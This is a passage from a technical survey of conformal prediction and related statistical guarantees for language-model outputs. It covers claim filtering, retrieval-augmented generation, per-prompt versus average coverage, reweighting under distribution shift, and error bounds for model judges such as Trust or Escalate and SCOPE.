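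Emmenegger and colleagues compared posterior sampling with their own version of claim filtering, which deletes whole sentences. They tested both methods with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies from FActScore and 500 MATH problems, and both met their targets. On MATH, claim filtering left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%, while posterior sampling lost fewer complete solutions as the target rose.

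The results for biographies were less clear. GPT-5.4, the judge, rated posterior sampling higher when abstentions were excluded but claim filtering higher when they were included, so it preferred a heavily cut biography to none. Non-empty biographies from posterior sampling were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The advantage of posterior sampling is therefore clearest for tasks where an incomplete answer is of little use. GPT-5.4 also graded the claims, and no human readers took part.

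Posterior sampling also requires far more grading than claim filtering, which needs only one graded response per prompt. Each FActScore split used 632 biographies for calibration with 20 responses each, which makes 12,640 responses to grade claim by claim. A model can do the grading, but then the guarantee depends on the model's grades.

### Systems that retrieve documents

Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. RAG reduces errors but does not guarantee a limit on them, so adding claim filtering is a natural step. Chen and colleagues tested the combination on FActScore, MATH and NaturalQuestions, using 13 open models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the reference text always contained what the model needed to answer. Real systems also retrieve irrelevant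 or incomplete documents, so their results would probably be worse.

Reference texts consistently improved the original responses. Given a Wikipedia page, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Giving the reference to the model that scored the claims also helped the filter keep more true claims. But at high factuality targets, the filter kept few true claims with every score and left many responses empty.

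Larger scoring models did not solve this. Bigger Llama models gave better scores, but bigger Qwen3 models gave worse ones. A small model trained to judge whether one text entails another did at least as well as the large models. The paper says this small model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Its table implies a factor of about 29 when each claim is scored once, so the larger figure may reflect scoring each claim five times and averaging.

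The guarantee also failed when the calibration examples did not match the new ones. Chen and colleagues compared two calibration sets: the 50 GPT-4 responses per dataset from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, and 50 responses from the model under test. With the GPT-4 responses, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on MATH. Some of the entailment scores still met the target for Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer true claims, and they did not meet it consistently for other models.

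In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones written by a language model. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. The test is severe because they kept only false claims that the model classified as text it could have generated.

Adding false claims to the calibration responses as well restored the guarantee when false claims were added at a rate at least as high as in the new responses. With 25% added to both, factuality reached the target, but considerably fewer responses had any claims left. The scores did not separate the added false claims from true ones, so the threshold had to rise until it removed both.

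## Coverage on average, coverage for this prompt, and changed conditions

A user who sees "90% coverage" beside a prediction set will naturally take the number to be about the question on the screen. But it is an average over all questions. Suppose that four fifths of the prompts are easy for the model and one fifth are hard:

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Coverage | Contribution to the average |
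|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97.5% | 78 points |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 12 points |
| All | 100% | 90% | 90 points |

The guarantee holds, yet a user who asks only hard questions gets sets that miss the correct answer 40% of the time.

Gaps like this occur in practice. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, an open model, write about eight kinds of subject. They filtered the claims with a single threshold, aiming for 80% of the filtered texts to contain no false claim. For films, 88% of the texts met that standard, but for artworks only 65% did. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered biographies were less reliable when few people had looked up their subjects on Wikipedia.

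For a single question with one fixed answer, coverage is the probability, over draws of the calibration set, that the threshold is high enough to include that answer. Suppose the threshold is usually close to 0.85. A correct answer that scores 0.30 will be included for nearly every calibration set, and one that scores 0.99 for almost none. So 90% coverage mostly means that about nine in ten questions have correct answers that are almost always included, not that each question has a 90% chance.

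### Looking only at small sets

A set with only one option can be less reliable than the overall coverage rate suggests, even though users may trust it more. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions get a single option, which is correct 510 times, and that the other 400 get larger sets, which contain the correct answer 390 times. Overall coverage is the promised 90%, but the single answers are right only 85% of the time. Larger sets do better because they can include the correct answer even when the model's first choice is wrong.

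As in a system that withholds answers, the guarantee ensures only that the error rate among single-option sets is at most α divided by their share of all sets. In this example, that limit is about 17%.

*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often prediction sets of different sizes missed the correct answer. With Qwen 2.5 14B on medical entrance exams and α = 0.34, sets with one, two and three options missed it 34%, 28% and 11% of the time, although the last figure varied greatly between splits. With Vicuna 7B, an older model, on clinical questions and α = 0.3, the miss rates were 32%, 38% and 21%, so sets with two options were the least reliable.

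### Why exact coverage for every prompt is out of reach

The obvious remedy would be a method with at least 90% coverage on each individual prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) sets out why this is impossible in any useful sense, building on proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. The result has three premises:

- The method promises coverage of at least 1 − α for practically every prompt.
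- The promise holds for any relationship between prompts and correct answers.
- No single prompt has a positive probability of occurring, so prompts never repeat.

If the answers are numbers, the method must then return intervals with infinite expected length at almost every prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of this result for any kind of answer, in which the set must include each candidate answer with probability at least 1 − α.

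The reason is that the calibration data contain almost no information about any small group of prompts. With 99 calibration examples and a group that makes up one millionth of all prompts, the chance that even one example comes from the group is at most 99 in a million, or about 0.01%. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same whether the correct answer to all the group's prompts was option A or option B, so the method would return the same sets. To meet its guarantee in both cases, it has to include A about 90% of the time and B about 90% of the time, and likewise every other option. Every prompt belongs to some such group, and as the groups get smaller, the required rate approaches exactly 90%.

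On questions with four options, the sets must therefore contain at least 3.6 options on average. Scoring the options at random produces sets of exactly this average size, so coverage for every prompt is possible, but only with sets too large to be useful.

Real prompts are finite strings of text, so each has some positive probability, but this barely weakens the requirement. If a prompt has probability p and the calibration set has n examples, the same argument requires every candidate response to be in the prompt's set with probability at least 1 − α − np. With 999 examples and a one-in-a-billion prompt, np is about one in a million. A help desk that receives the same 50 questions every day is different, because the developer can collect enough examples of each question.

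*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) emphasises that the theorem does not affect the average guarantee. The theorem also does not rule out methods that make assumptions. For example, if similar prompts have similar score distributions, a method can use data from neighbouring prompts and approach the target coverage on each prompt as the data grow. But the data alone cannot confirm that the assumption holds for a given prompt.

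Suppose a developer grades one response to each of 1,000 different prompts and finds 700 acceptable. Each response may have had a 70% chance of being acceptable, or 70% of the prompts may have been certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. With only one grade per prompt, the data can look the same in both cases. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that, without assumptions, a valid confidence interval for the probability that a particular response is acceptable cannot shrink to zero length however many examples there are, if prompts never repeat. This holds even if the interval only has to be right on average over prompts.

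### Groups named in advance and reweightings

A developer can get coverage for groups of prompts because groups recur even when individual prompts do not. The developer divides the calibration set by group and computes a threshold for each, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the opening example, the hard prompts would get a higher threshold and larger sets, the easy prompts a lower threshold and smaller sets, and both groups would have 90% coverage. The developer has to define the groups without looking at the calibration scores, and must be able to assign a new prompt to a group without knowing its correct answer.

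Calibrating each group separately takes much more data. Dividing 999 examples among ten equal groups leaves about 100 for each, so the standard deviation of long-run coverage rises from 0.9 to about 3 percentage points. Combining ten topics, five languages and four age groups makes 200 groups with about five examples each. At α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine, so every set would contain every candidate.

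Cherian and colleagues use a method that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès published in 2023, which allows groups to overlap. It requires

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in a chosen class

where X is the new prompt and C is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others, the equation sets coverage on medical prompts to exactly 1 − α. If f is the length of the prompt, it does the same for an average in which longer prompts count for more. Each non-negative f therefore describes a different mix of prompts on which coverage is on target. Allowing every possible f would be the same as demanding exact coverage for every prompt, so the class has to be limited.

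The method meets these conditions by replacing the single threshold with a function of the prompt's features, which it fits by quantile regression. For α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the function falls below a calibration score and 0.1 for each unit it rises above one. The best fit therefore lies above about 90% of the scores, for each group or weighting in the class. The fit also includes the new example with a trial score, and a small random step makes coverage exact.

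### Three adaptive methods for claim filtering

Cherian and colleagues applied this to filtering claims in biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they divided into five groups by page views. A model graded the claims against Wikipedia. Coverage was accurate in all five groups, but the filter removed more claims from biographies of obscure people. The researchers used 5,890 biographies for calibration and allowed up to three false claims per biography, a lenient standard they chose so that they could give a non-trivial guarantee for every group.

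Their second method changes the error level from prompt to prompt. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering to meet a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole response, while filtering to meet a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method learns which level would keep at least 70% of the claims, then calibrates so that the stated level is right on average. Within each chosen group, of the responses it labels 70% to 80% likely to be free of false claims, 70% to 80% should be free of them.

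This gives calibrated confidence with a guarantee, but the user no longer chooses the error level. In the medical tests, the stated levels ranged from 50% to 85%. At a fixed level of 90%, a better combination of claim scores raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. The experiment used 1,421 graded responses to learn the scores and levels, and another 2,354 for calibration. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had written, so "factual" here means consistent with those references.

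Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, keep the error level fixed and compute a separate threshold for each group. They also change the score. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the method combines their estimates. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities one by one. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.34. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the first three claims. (The full method also decides at random whether to keep one more claim at the boundary.)

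The table shows the share of claims kept at a 90% target. All three methods had 89% or 90% coverage overall on these two datasets.

| Dataset | One threshold for all | Cherian and colleagues' method, fixed level | Noh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |

Part of this gain probably comes from using three large models to check the claims, while the method of Cherian and colleagues used repeated samples from one model. Separate thresholds did even out coverage. At an 80% target, coverage for responses to medical questions with a high risk of false claims rose from 73% with a single threshold to 80% with group thresholds. But every group needs its own calibration examples. At a 95% target, the method also kept only 30% of the claims on medical questions and 13% in biographies.

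Noh and colleagues object that a changing error level is unsuitable for medicine or law. When they let it vary on the biographies, Cherian and colleagues' method kept 26% of the claims with 72% coverage, while Noh and colleagues' method kept 28% with 90% coverage. The 72% coverage did not violate the first method's guarantee, which was for a lower level of coverage. But the comparison does show that better scores can make it unnecessary to lower the guarantee so much.

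Instead of using named groups, Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They divide each score by this prediction and then calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. They prove only the average guarantee, and their evidence for more even coverage comes from experiments.

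With Gemma 3 12B, coverage for artworks rose from 65% to 81%, and the average distance from the 80% target across the eight categories fell from 6.5 to 0.9 points. With Mistral 7B, that distance fell from 3.6 to 0.9 points. These distances were calculated after averaging over 100 random splits, and results varied more between splits than with a single threshold. When this variation is included, a typical split was 5 to 6 points off target under either method for Mistral 7B, while for Gemma the typical error fell from about 8 to about 6 points. A developer who calibrates only once would therefore gain less than the averages suggest.

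The experiment used 300 texts per category, with 720 in total for training the predictor and 960 for calibration. The method evened out coverage across categories, but the filter still removed 80% to 92% of the claims in each one, about as many overall as with a single threshold.

### When new prompts differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees require the new prompts to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts. A change of topic can badly violate this requirement. When Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology questions with α = 0.28, its prediction sets missed the correct answer on up to 83% of mathematics questions. The sets averaged fewer than one option on other subjects, so many were empty, and their small size did not indicate certainty.

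After a model update, multiple-choice calibration examples can be rescored without new grading, because the correct answers have not changed. For open-ended questions, someone has to grade the updated model's new responses.

Coverage can also fall because users adapt. If they come to trust a system and ask it harder questions, the share of hard prompts in the opening example might rise from a fifth to a half. Coverage would then fall from 90% to about 79%, even though the model and the individual questions were the same as before. Separate thresholds protect against this change, since 90% coverage in each group gives 90% under any mix of the groups. They do not help if the questions within a group become harder.

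### Reweighting by likelihood ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a correction for a changed mix of prompts in 2019. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe it and adapt it to language models. Each calibration example gets the weight

r(x) = (probability of prompt x among new prompts) / (probability of x among calibration prompts)

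The threshold is then the lowest score for which the examples at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the new prompt's weight, which the method places at an infinite score.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 easy and 20 hard questions, and half of the new prompts are hard. Each easy example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the old threshold admits 78 easy and 12 hard examples, their combined weight is 48.75 + 30 = 78.75. For a new hard prompt, the total weight is 50 + 50 + 2.5 = 102.5, so the 90% target is 92.25. The threshold has to rise until it admits, for instance, all 80 easy examples and 17 hard ones, with a combined weight of 92.5.

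Reweighting the calibration examples restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the correct answers to a given prompt have the same distribution as before. The second condition fails for "Who is the prime minister?" after an election changes the answer. The calibration set must also include the kinds of prompts that now occur, because no finite weight can make up for missing examples.

Reweighting also wastes some data. Lin and colleagues measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

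Developers have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish new prompts from old ones. Noh and colleagues tried this with simple features such as prompt length. After they calibrated on easy medical questions and tested on hard ones, coverage in three risk groups was 65% to 77%, against a target of 80%. Reweighting brought coverage to between 75% and 84%, but two groups were still below the target.

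Estimating the weights is much harder with the full text of prompts. A classifier may distinguish new prompts from calibration prompts so easily that nearly all the weight goes to the infinite score, and the sets then contain every candidate. Lin and colleagues therefore classify prompt embeddings and replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. The method needs a batch of new prompts but not their correct answers.

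The resulting guarantee is weaker. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap that depends on how much the score distributions differ between old and new prompts. The gap is small if prompts with nearby embeddings have similar score distributions, but the developer cannot verify this assumption without grading answers to the new prompts. It is plausible for two wordings of one question, but less so for two similar-looking medical questions when the model knows the answer to only one.

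Lin and colleagues tested the method on 272 pairs of MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other, with 16 open models and a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs. Their method raised median coverage for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also made the prediction sets moderately larger. Coverage improved most where it had been lowest, though any method that enlarges the sets would produce some of this pattern, because coverage that is already high has little room to rise.

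### Declining unfamiliar prompts

SConU, the method of Wang and colleagues, tests each new prompt before answering. It measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers, then compares this with the uncertainty on the calibration prompts to get a p-value, just as for candidate answers. The system declines to answer if the p-value is low. With 99 calibration prompts, the p-value is 0.01 if the model is more uncertain on the new prompt than on any of them. A stricter version counts only calibration prompts whose prediction sets would have contained the correct answer.

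On the mathematics questions that remained after this test, the miss rate fell from 83% to 15%. With the stricter version, each remaining question got a single answer, and in most pairs of subjects every answer was correct. Llama 3.1 8B gets many of these exam questions wrong, so the test presumably excluded a large share of them.

The test relies on unfamiliar prompts making the model unusually uncertain. If the model confidently repeats a false answer on a new topic, the prompt will pass. Passing also does not prove exchangeability, because a prompt from a different source can still produce ordinary uncertainty. The results show that the filter can prevent many errors, but they do not establish a coverage guarantee for the prompts that pass.

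### Reading set size as the uncertainty of one case

Set size depends on the question, α and the score, and it can also depend on the other prompts. In the method of Lin and colleagues, all questions in a batch share one threshold, so a question can get a larger set because the others are unfamiliar. They warn against taking these larger sets as a sign that the model itself has become reliable.

Within one system, with a fixed α and the same number of options, a larger set means the model's score rules out fewer answers to that question. A user may read this as greater uncertainty about the case if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts and graded tests show that the model's first choice is wrong more often when the set is larger. Set size then ranks cases by uncertainty but does not give the probability of error for each one.

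To attach a probability, the developer has to grade a separate sample and report results by set size. If 510 of 600 single-option sets are right, the label for such a set should be "about 85%", with a margin of roughly 3 points, even though the system has 90% coverage overall. The label is still an average over everyone who gets a single option, including people who ask the kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong.

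## What a preference label measures and how its error can be bounded

The guarantees so far apply to responses that pass or fail a check. When a model judge supplies preference labels instead, a developer who wants to bound the judge's error must first decide whose preferences the labels should match.

### Whose preference

Two acceptable answers to the Suez Canal question are "1869" and "The canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction". Suppose 60% of readers prefer the full sentence and a model judge picks it. Whether this verdict counts as an error depends on what the developer compares it with. The table gives the chance of an error for this pair and for another pair where 90% of readers agree with the judge.

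| The verdict has to match | 60% of readers agree with it | 90% of readers agree with it |
|---|---|---|
| the choice of one random annotator | 40% | 10% |
| the majority of three annotators | 35% | 3% |
| the majority of five annotators | 32% | 1% |
| the majority of all readers | 0% | 0% |

A developer could also ask the judge to estimate the share of readers who prefer each response. The correct output for the first pair would then be "60%", because simply picking one response would not show that readers disagree.

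In practice, what a judge's error is measured against often depends on the dataset. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) bounds a judge's disagreement with the majority of annotators. But two of its three main datasets have only one human label per pair, so for those the bound applies to disagreement with one person. With such labels, even a perfect judge of majority opinion can keep its error at or below 10% only by accepting pairs on which, on average, at least 90% of people agree.

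### The Bradley–Terry formula

Developers usually model the share of people who prefer each response with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a score r, and

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Developers fit the scores to thousands of preference labels to rank models or to train a reward model, which scores another model's responses during training.

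The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every probability the same, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of the scale. The formula also implies that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. It therefore rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although these occur in judgments of summaries.

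A 60% probability that a reader prefers the full sentence to the bare year could mean that every reader is undecided and leans slightly towards the sentence, or that 60% of readers always want the sentence and 40% always want the year. In the second case, a system that follows the majority will consistently disappoint the same 40%.

### A judge's mistakes and people's disagreement

When a judge disagrees with a human label, the judge may have misjudged the pair, or the labeler may hold a minority preference. We can distinguish these cases only if several people label the same pair.

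Jung and colleagues collected three to five labels for each of 600 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They measured agreement as the share of annotators who chose the majority's response. Agreement averaged 90.2% on the pairs their system judged and 81.5% on those it declined to judge, so the system tended to abstain where people disagreed more. The two groups did not differ significantly in the relative length of the responses or in their word overlap, which suggests that the system was not relying on those features to decide when to abstain.

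The agreement figures overstate how much annotators agree, because at least half of them will always choose the same response. If all of them tossed coins, average agreement would still be 75% with three annotators and 69% with four or five. Annotators' choices on the pairs that the system declined to judge are therefore closer to random than 81.5% suggests. Still, annotators agreed clearly on many of these pairs, so some abstentions came from the judge's own limits.

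On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 disagreed with about 22% of the single human labels when it judged every pair. In the sample of 600, between 10% and 18% of individual votes went against the majority, depending on whether the system had judged the pair. Disagreement among people may therefore account for much of GPT-4's 22%. The comparison is rough because the original labels came from the website's users and the additional ones came from screened, paid annotators.

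People can also be wrong about the facts when they all agree. In one of the paper's examples, every annotator preferred a biography that calls Nikola Tesla "she".

### Position, length and self-preference bias

Some of a judge's errors are systematic. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, review evidence of three biases in model judges:

- **Position bias** favours a response because of its place in the prompt.
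- **Length bias** favours longer responses.
- **Self-preference bias** favours text that resembles what the judge would write itself.

Their results give an indirect measure of position bias. They compared verdicts from a single random order of the two responses with verdicts averaged over both orders, for four judges on three datasets. Averaging raised accuracy in all twelve cases, by 0.1 to 5 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.7%. The order may have changed many more verdicts than these gains indicate, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out.

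Position bias is an error under any sensible target, because a verdict should not depend on the order of the responses. Length bias is not always an error, because if the annotators also prefer longer responses, a judge with the same preference will match their labels more often. It becomes an error when the judge favors length more than the annotators do, or when the developer wants to measure something that the annotators' preference for length obscures.

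### Why a prediction set adds little

A developer could treat the choice between A and B as a multiple-choice question and build a conformal set. With two labels, the possible sets are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty set. Suppose the calibrated threshold keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9, the set is {A}. If it gives A 0.7, the set is {A, B}, which is certain to contain the right label but doesn't tell the user which one it is.

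The set {A, B} therefore amounts to an abstention, and the method reduces to accepting verdicts with a confidence above 0.8. As with other single-option sets, the error rate among these verdicts can exceed α. For example, if α = 0.1 and half of the pairs get both labels, up to 20% of the accepted verdicts can be wrong. It is more useful to let the judge abstain explicitly and to bound the error rate among accepted verdicts.

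Prediction sets would be more useful with more candidates, since they could, for example, narrow eight responses to two. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for model judges cover only pairs, and extends them to larger groups.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung and colleagues' method bounds the error rate among accepted verdicts at α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. It uses several judges, ordered from cheapest to strongest.

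1. Show the judge a few pairs with the choices of one human annotator, and ask which response that annotator would prefer in the new pair. Repeat this with examples from other annotators, typically five in all.
2. Average the judge's probabilities over these simulated annotators. The verdict is the response with the higher average, and that average is the confidence.
3. Start with a strict confidence threshold and loosen it step by step, as COIN does, for as long as the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit on the error rate is at most α.
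4. Pass the pairs that this judge declines to the next judge, which gets its own threshold from the calibration pairs that reach it. If the last judge also declines, the system abstains.

Suppose five simulated annotators prefer response A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4. The average is 0.74, so the system accepts the verdict for A at a threshold of 0.7 and escalates the pair at a threshold of 0.8.

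With three judges, each may use only a third of δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a threshold passes with 33 accepted calibration pairs if no verdicts are wrong, or with 200 if at most 12 verdicts are wrong. As with COIN, the search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough pairs to pass. The published proof uses a bound for one fixed threshold on a threshold chosen from the data, which is not valid in general. Testing a preset list of thresholds in order, as in Learn Then Test, fixes this problem.

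The simulated annotators gave much better confidence scores than the judge's token probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chat responses, the calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.095 and the AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. But when Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, the calibration error was still 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore came from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people. On summaries, random labels also gave most of the gain in calibration, but almost none of the gain in AUROC.

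The researchers tested the full method on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with several human labels per pair. The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They used 500 calibration pairs, a target of 90% agreement with the human majority and δ = 0.1, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Pairs accepted | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
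| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, loosest threshold with under 10% error on the calibration pairs | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show how the binomial limit helps. Both methods accepted a little over half of the pairs, but the method that chose its threshold by observed error missed the target in more than half of the runs. Trust or Escalate missed it in 9.2% of runs, just under the 10% that δ allows. GPT-4 Turbo made only 43.5% of Trust or Escalate's accepted verdicts, and cheaper judges made the rest.

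On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the system accepted 63.2% of pairs and reached the target in 91.0% of runs. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much as that GPT-4 baseline and still accepted 60.9% of pairs, so the other four added little here.

The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some models and judging answers from others. The system still reached each target from 70% to 90% in more than nine in ten runs, although at 90% it accepted only 32% of pairs. All the answers came from the same website, so the change was fairly mild. The judges are several generations old, and newer ones would presumably accept more pairs, but disagreement among people would still limit how many.

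### SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues use a single judge and ask it about every pair in both orders. Let p̄ be the average of the two probabilities that it gives to response A. The verdict is A if p̄ is above 0.5, and the uncertainty score is the entropy

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.75 when it comes second, the average p̄ is 0.85 and the entropy is 0.42. A judge that favours the first position might give A 0.9 and then 0.1. The average is then 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69, so the system will normally abstain. Entropy adds nothing to the averaging here, because it always falls as p̄ moves away from 0.5. A threshold on the distance of p̄ from 0.5 would accept the same verdicts.

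Averaging a judge's scores over both response orders does not remove other biases, such as a bias toward longer responses. If the judge gives the longer response 0.9 in both orders because of its length, the average is still 0.9, which looks like high confidence.

This score ranked errors better than simulated annotators did in all six comparisons. For Qwen2.5 14B on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.600 for simulated annotators. But the simulated-annotator baseline counted five annotators' votes, which can give only three levels of confidence, whereas Jung and colleagues average the annotators' probabilities. SCOPE's score requires access to token probabilities.

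**The error budget.** SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold for which the accepted calibration verdicts satisfy

Σ (error − α) ≤ −1

where error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. At α = 0.1, each correct verdict counts −0.1 and each wrong one +0.9. Ten correct verdicts with no errors meet the condition exactly. One error requires 19 correct verdicts, since 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, and each further error requires nine more. Among 200 accepted verdicts, 19 may be wrong. For a single judge with δ = 0.1, the exact binomial limit would allow only 14, because it protects against an unlucky calibration set and SCOPE's condition aims only at the average.

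Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs from each dataset, calibrated on half, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows results for α = 0.1. Each cell gives the judge's error rate when it sees each pair in only one order and never abstains, followed by the share of verdicts that SCOPE accepted.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
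| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9%, 24.6% | 24.3%, 59.4% | 24.9%, 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8%, 50.4% | 15.0%, 89.2% | 22.1%, 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7%, 50.2% | 12.0%, 98.3% | 21.9%, 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5%, 54.3% | 13.4%, 93.5% | 19.8%, 58.3% |

The average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every cell. Because these averages are so close to the 10% target, the error presumably exceeded 10% in many individual runs. A stricter target greatly reduced the share of pairs the system accepted. At α = 0.05 on MT-Bench, it accepted 1.8% of pairs with Qwen2.5 7B and 7.2% with Llama 3.1 70B.

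All four judges date from 2024, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. A more important limitation is that Badshah and colleagues removed every pair that the annotators had called a tie. A developer with new pairs cannot know which ones people would call ties. If a fifth of the accepted verdicts are on such pairs and 10% of the others are wrong, 28% of the accepted verdicts are errors when every verdict on a tie counts as one. Ties may also help explain why agreement was much lower in *Trust or Escalate*, where GPT-4 agreed with only 63.2% of the labels in a dataset that allowed ties.

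### Whether SCOPE's proof holds

The theorem in SCOPE states that if the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable, at most a fraction α of accepted verdicts are wrong on average, whatever score is used. The proof in the paper's appendix does not establish this.

The faulty step treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs at the chosen threshold. But SCOPE chooses that threshold using only the calibration pairs, because their errors at it met the budget. They may have met it partly by chance, and that chance does not carry over to the new pair. This is harmless in ordinary conformal risk control, where a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. In SCOPE a stricter threshold can increase the loss, just as it can increase the error rate among released answers.

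A simple case shows that the theorem itself is false as stated. Suppose that a judge is wrong on 25% of pairs and that its uncertainty score is pure noise. SCOPE should then abstain on every pair. But in about 7% of large calibration sets, the verdicts with the lowest scores happen to include enough correct ones to meet the error budget at α = 0.1. SCOPE then accepts new verdicts with similarly low scores, and because the scores are noise, 25% of these are wrong. With the other calibration sets it accepts nothing, so the error rate among all the verdicts it ever accepts is 25%, which breaks the guarantee. Split conformal prediction keeps valid coverage even with a noise score, although the resulting sets are useless.

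SCOPE took its budget from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025). The proof in *LEC* contains the same step and cites conformal risk control to support it. But *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the method can exceed its target by an arbitrary amount when a stricter setting can increase the loss.

Two later papers examine how large the excess can be. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) analyses nearly the same rule and adds a term for stability, meaning how much the result changes when one example is removed. If the score ranks errors well, the threshold barely moves and the term is small. Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.006 for an image classifier with 1,000 calibration examples. This is an average over all cases, so dividing it by the acceptance rate gives the possible excess among accepted ones. If the system accepts a quarter of cases, that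 excess is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The estimate came from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that such estimates are reliable.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a bound that assumes nothing about the quality of the score. With 1,000 independent calibration examples and a preset list of 100 thresholds, the excess over the target is at most 0.056 when averaged over all cases, including those the judge does not accept. For a judge that accepts half of the pairs, this allows an error rate of about 21% among accepted pairs when the target is 10%. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, the excess under this rule cannot shrink at a faster rate than the bound as the calibration set grows.

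Given SCOPE's measured error rates, the real excess was probably small. This is consistent with its score ranking errors reasonably well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.82 on these datasets. A developer with a similar score can use the budget as a practical rule, but should check the error on separate labelled pairs.

Exact binomial limits give a valid guarantee when thresholds are tested in a preset order. Wang and colleagues call such limits overly conservative and report that LEC accepted more correct answers. Part of that advantage comes from LEC trying to control only the average error, and its proof for the average fails. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use exact binomial limits for another task, in which the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. Their search compares many pairs of thresholds, so they also report a stricter variant that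 corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Using accepted verdicts to rank models

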